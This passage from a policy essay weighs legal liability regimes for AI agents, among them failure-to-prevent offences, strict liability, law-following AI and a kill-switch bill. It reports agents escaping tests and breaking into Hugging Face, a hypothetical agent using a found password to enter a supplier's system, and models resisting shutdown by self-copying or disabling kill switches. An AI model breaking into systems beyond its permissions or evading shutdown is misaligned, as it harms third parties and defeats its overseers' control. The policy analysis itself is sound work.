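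Any model that is good at programming can hack to some extent, so nearly every leading developer would meet the "should have known" test. In practice, a developer's guilt would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the industry does not yet have a settled standard for that.

The best objection to the bill is that it might send people to prison for carelessness. The present Act already punishes careless damage with up to a year in prison, but only if the defendant meant to break in. 葉 reports that Murphy has said executives could face prison under the bill. Anthropic's agents got out of their tests because of a configuration error, and prison seems a harsh response to an engineer's mistake. The objection is much weaker against fines for companies, which would probably be the bill's main effect.

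Open-weight models pose another difficulty, because users can train the safeguards out of their own copies. A jury might decide that the developer had done what it could, leaving only the operator to prosecute, whom the police may never find. Or it might decide that no safeguard on such a model is reasonable, which would amount to a ban on publishing capable open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they improve defences and transparency.

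Hawley's position is unusual in his party. On September 29, President Trump met AI executives who had signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". At Hawley's hearing the next day, other Republicans focused on the need to stay ahead of China.

### Florida's threat of dissolution

Florida's Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed in September 2026, has little in common with the federal bill of the same name, which covers agents' logs and inventories. Forkast reports that Florida's proposal would assign criminal liability based on who had practical control. A developer could not easily shift blame to a user if the system's design or safety settings had made the crime easier, and a guilty company could face dissolution.

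Practical control is a sensible test. In the Tempe case, it would have directed attention to Uber, which had turned off the Volvo's automatic brakes and taken the second person out of the car. The threat of dissolution also addresses the problem that a company cannot go to prison. In Becker's model, dissolution raises the penalty to everything the company owns.

But prosecutors may be reluctant to use a penalty that severe. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The firm collapsed, and tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs, though most had never worked on Enron's accounts. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A prosecutor who remembers that case will hesitate to dissolve an AI company over a break-in, and the penalty will deter companies very little if they don't expect anyone to use it.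 A state can also generally dissolve only companies organised under its own law. Florida could stop a Delaware company from doing business there, which is a serious penalty, but the company could still operate elsewhere.

### Failing to prevent harm

A failure-to-prevent offence makes a company guilty when somebody acting for it does harm, unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions. Britain has had such offences for bribery since 2011 and for tax evasion since 2017. Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added one for fraud. The prosecutor must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

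*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) adapts this model to AI. Slabe, a lawyer by training, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. Under his proposal, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system, but not that the AI knew or intended anything. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Deployment would include internal use, so an agent that escaped from a test would count as deployed.

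The company would have to prove that it took care, because it has the logs and employs the people who decided how to run the agent. Slabe wants the trial to examine the safeguards in public. That does not happen in a private partnership like the one OpenAI and Hugging Face formed to repair the damage. A court could also put a convicted company on probation and order it to run a supervised compliance programme.

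A drawback of shifting the burden of proof is that a company would lose even if the jury thought it exactly as likely as not that the company had been careful. The US Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that legislatures can make defendants prove some defences. Slabe also cites *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew about the rats, though he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the problem. His fine was only $250, and the Court might be less willing to accept a reversed burden if the penalty were large enough to matter to a company like OpenAI.

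"Breadth" seems the wrong word for this small defect, because Slabe's offence depends on harm rather than on a crime.

A shopping agent that persuades thousands of customers to leave a store may cost the store more than a burglary would, even though it has done nothing wrong. A statute would therefore have to specify which kinds of harm it covers.

Slabe concedes that offences of this type rarely produce convictions, but says they are meant to change how companies behave. The British record gives him some support. In 2017 the engine maker Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million to settle charges that included failing to prevent bribery, without being convicted.

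### Treating the agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would keep the existing offences and change the rule about whose conduct counts as a company's. As Slabe describes the proposal, the law should treat an AI system like an employee of the company that controls it and benefits from what it does. *Respondeat superior* would then make the company liable for the system's crimes, as it made the railroad liable for its traffic manager's rebates.

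The agent still has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to the company. Diamantis would have courts infer a culpable state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove, since investigating how these systems behave is complex and expensive. He also objects that under *respondeat superior*, a company's precautions don't affect whether it is guilty.

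The proposal may also achieve less than it seems to. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, written soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, made a similar suggestion. One reader replied that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee, so OpenAI would probably have avoided charges even if a human had done the hacking. Another pointed out that the human could at least be prosecuted and fired.

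### One break-in under both rules

Suppose a grocery chain builds an agent to keep its shelves stocked. A dairy stops answering the agent's messages about a late delivery. The agent finds a dairy worker's password in an old email, logs into the dairy's scheduling system and moves the chain's order to the front. The dairy spends $400,000 investigating the break-in and repairing its schedule. The chain had told the agent to stay out of other companies' systems, and it kept a full log. But it let the agent connect to any address on the internet, although the agent needed only about fifty.

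Under Slabe's offence, the threshold comes first. If the statute sets it at $1 million, the chain has committed no crime. If it is $100,000, the chain has to defend its precautions. The instruction and the log help, but the open connection does not. Say that a list of permitted addresses would have cost $4,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of such a break-in from 3 percent to 1 percent. On average it would have saved

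0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000 a year,

or twice its cost, so a jury could fairly call it unreasonable to go without one. Paying people to watch the agent day and night would cost far more than the $12,000 a year that it could save at most, and the chain should not be convicted for leaving that out.

Under Diamantis's rule, the break-in counts as the chain's own act because the chain controls the agent and wanted the milk. The instruction to stay out is no defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), an appeals court upheld a company's conviction over a purchasing agent's threats to a supplier, although his managers had told him not to make them. The prosecutor still has to prove intent. If the log records that the agent got into eleven other suppliers' systems that year, that is strong evidence of intent. A single break-in is weak evidence, and the chain would probably be acquitted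 despite its poor precautions.

Slabe's offence gives the better answer in this case, because liability depends on something the chain could have done differently. But most grocery chains would buy such an agent from a software company. Slabe's offence, as he words it, applies to a defendant that developed and deployed the system, so the chain would not be liable even if it had removed the list of permitted addresses itself. Diamantis's rule would still apply to the chain. A legislature could fix Slabe's offence by writing "developed or deployed".

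### Liability without fault

A simpler option is to impose liability without proof of fault. Krook proposes strict liability for users, and for people whom agents hire, when the risk is common knowledge. He would add separate offences for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. The forum post goes further, proposing that anyone who deploys an AI system be criminally liable for its actions. Google would be liable for a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, as would a private person who ran one at home.

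A reader of the post objected that if your dog bites someone, you should pay the medical bills, but it would be absurd for a court to treat you as if you had bitten the victim. The author replied that companies mostly pay fines, and that the law could be lenient with individuals. Another reader asked why, in that case, the law shouldn't use civil liability in the first place. Strict criminal liability would remove the need to prove a guilty mind, but it would make defendants harder to find, because it would encourage careful users to set up shell companies for their agents and give everyone a reason to make agents harder to trace.

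A very good argument for strict liability is that it encourages companies to study their models' dangers. Under a negligence rule, this research creates evidence that prosecutors and victims can use against the company, so it may choose not to do it. Under strict liability, the company is liable for harm whether or not it did the research, so it has a strong reason to find the danger first. The argument applies equally well to civil suits, which carry no risk of prison.

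Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict civil liability. According to Slabe, Weil puts developing the most advanced AI in the same class as keeping wild animals. A tiger's owner pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was, and a developer would likewise pay for the harm its AI did. A narrower proposal from LawAI, a research institute, would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because the attackers may have too little money to compensate anyone. Ohm told the senators he favoured strict liability for serious injury or death, and a right for victims to sue over agents' cyberattacks. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls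 out AI liability proposal*).

Damages can't exceed what a company owns, which is one of Shavell's reasons for regulating in advance. If a company worth $20 billion risks causing a $500 billion disaster, it stands to lose only 4 percent of the harm. Weil's 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk offers an answer, which is to collect the money early. Courts would award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters. Suppose that there are 100 small accidents of a certain kind for every disaster. Each small accident should then cost the company an extra

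$500 billion / 100 = $5 billion,

which it can pay. This is ingenious, but nobody knows the real ratio, and the disaster might come first. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation. In the case of the dairy, $5 billion would be 12,500 times.

California has made a smaller change with AB 316, in force since January 2026, which stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil suit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, cites both AB 316 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as reasons for companies that run agents to worry. But under AB 316 the victim still has to establish liability, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Nor does the law help a prosecutor who cannot prove that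 anyone had a guilty mind. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has sued several AI companies, thinks that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to hold companies liable, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

### Punishing the AI

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, considers convicting an AI system itself when it causes harm for which no guilty person exists or can be found. It argues that the usual objection, that software has no guilty mind, is weaker than it looks, because courts already attribute employees' states of mind to corporations and some offences require no guilty mind. Punishing an AI system might deter the people who would lose money if a court shut it down. A court could also use a conviction to acknowledge publicly that the victims had been wronged.

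Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decided against punishing AI, because it would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks, such as pressure to give AI systems rights as well as duties. They preferred modest changes to the offences that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. That seems right, since punishing AI would deter almost entirely through its effect on people, whom the law can threaten directly.

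The case for punishing AI systems is weaker still because they can be copied. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot called Sarai that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged him like that would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But if a court had ordered Sarai's deletion, its company could have started an identical chatbot the same day. Deletion might therefore not have kept the chatbot out of use the way prison keeps a burglar, who can't be copied, off the streets.

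A court could instead punish every copy of a model. One reader of the forum post suggested making it illegal to run a convicted model, or closely related ones, until the developer proved that it was safer. This would reduce the developer's income and at least make it an offence to run a dangerous open-weight model. Other readers objected that businesses could lose a product because of what a stranger's agent had done, and that people can trick almost any model into breaking the law. Such a ban would be much like a product recall, which a regulator can order without a conviction.

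### Agents built to obey the law

The proposals above apply after harm has occurred. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to. If the grocery chain's agent had been built this way, it would not have used the password it found. The law would impose duties on agents without treating them as people or giving them rights. A government could require agents in high-stakes work to be built this way and punish a company that deployed one that wasn't, before anyone got hurt.

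One way to apply laws written for people to software is to say that an agent breaks the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this fails for laws that apply only to AI, such as a rule requiring agents to carry a registration code, because no human could break them. Giving agents duties of their own would avoid the problem, though courts would still have to decide when several copies of a model count as one actor.

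Giving AI agents duties of their own would also help Diamantis's proposal, because a court could then attribute an agent's breach to the company.

The main difficulty is getting agents to obey. The OpenAI agent had enough legal knowledge to call its own attack "arguably unauthorized." Developers would have to make agents give the law more weight than finishing the task, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. An agent that applied the strictest reading of every vague statute would also be of little use. Criminals could retrain an open-weight model to stop obeying the law. Law-following agents would therefore prevent accidents only at companies that want to avoid them. That would still be valuable, because the break-ins of 2026 were mostly accidents of that kind.

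### An off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a response proportionate to the danger, such as limiting access to a system, restricting what it can do or shutting it down. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’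 bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

The bill mainly helps with the last of the six conditions, that society can bear the harm, because it could stop an incident from growing. The reports and records would also make harm easier to notice and trace. The bill would not require proof that a company had wanted a break-in.

Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the bill's maximum penalty is $20 million per violation, which is small for the largest companies. A developer with $30 billion in yearly sales takes in that much in about six hours, so it might lose more by obeying a one-day shutdown order than by paying a single fine. The bill would work better if each hour of disobedience counted as a new violation.

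A capable agent may also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the kill switch, and that researchers have already caught them trying all three. The developer's switch would not reach copies on other people's machines, including downloaded open-weight models.

Even a perfect off switch works only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own computers, but nobody there knew about the attack in time to stop them.
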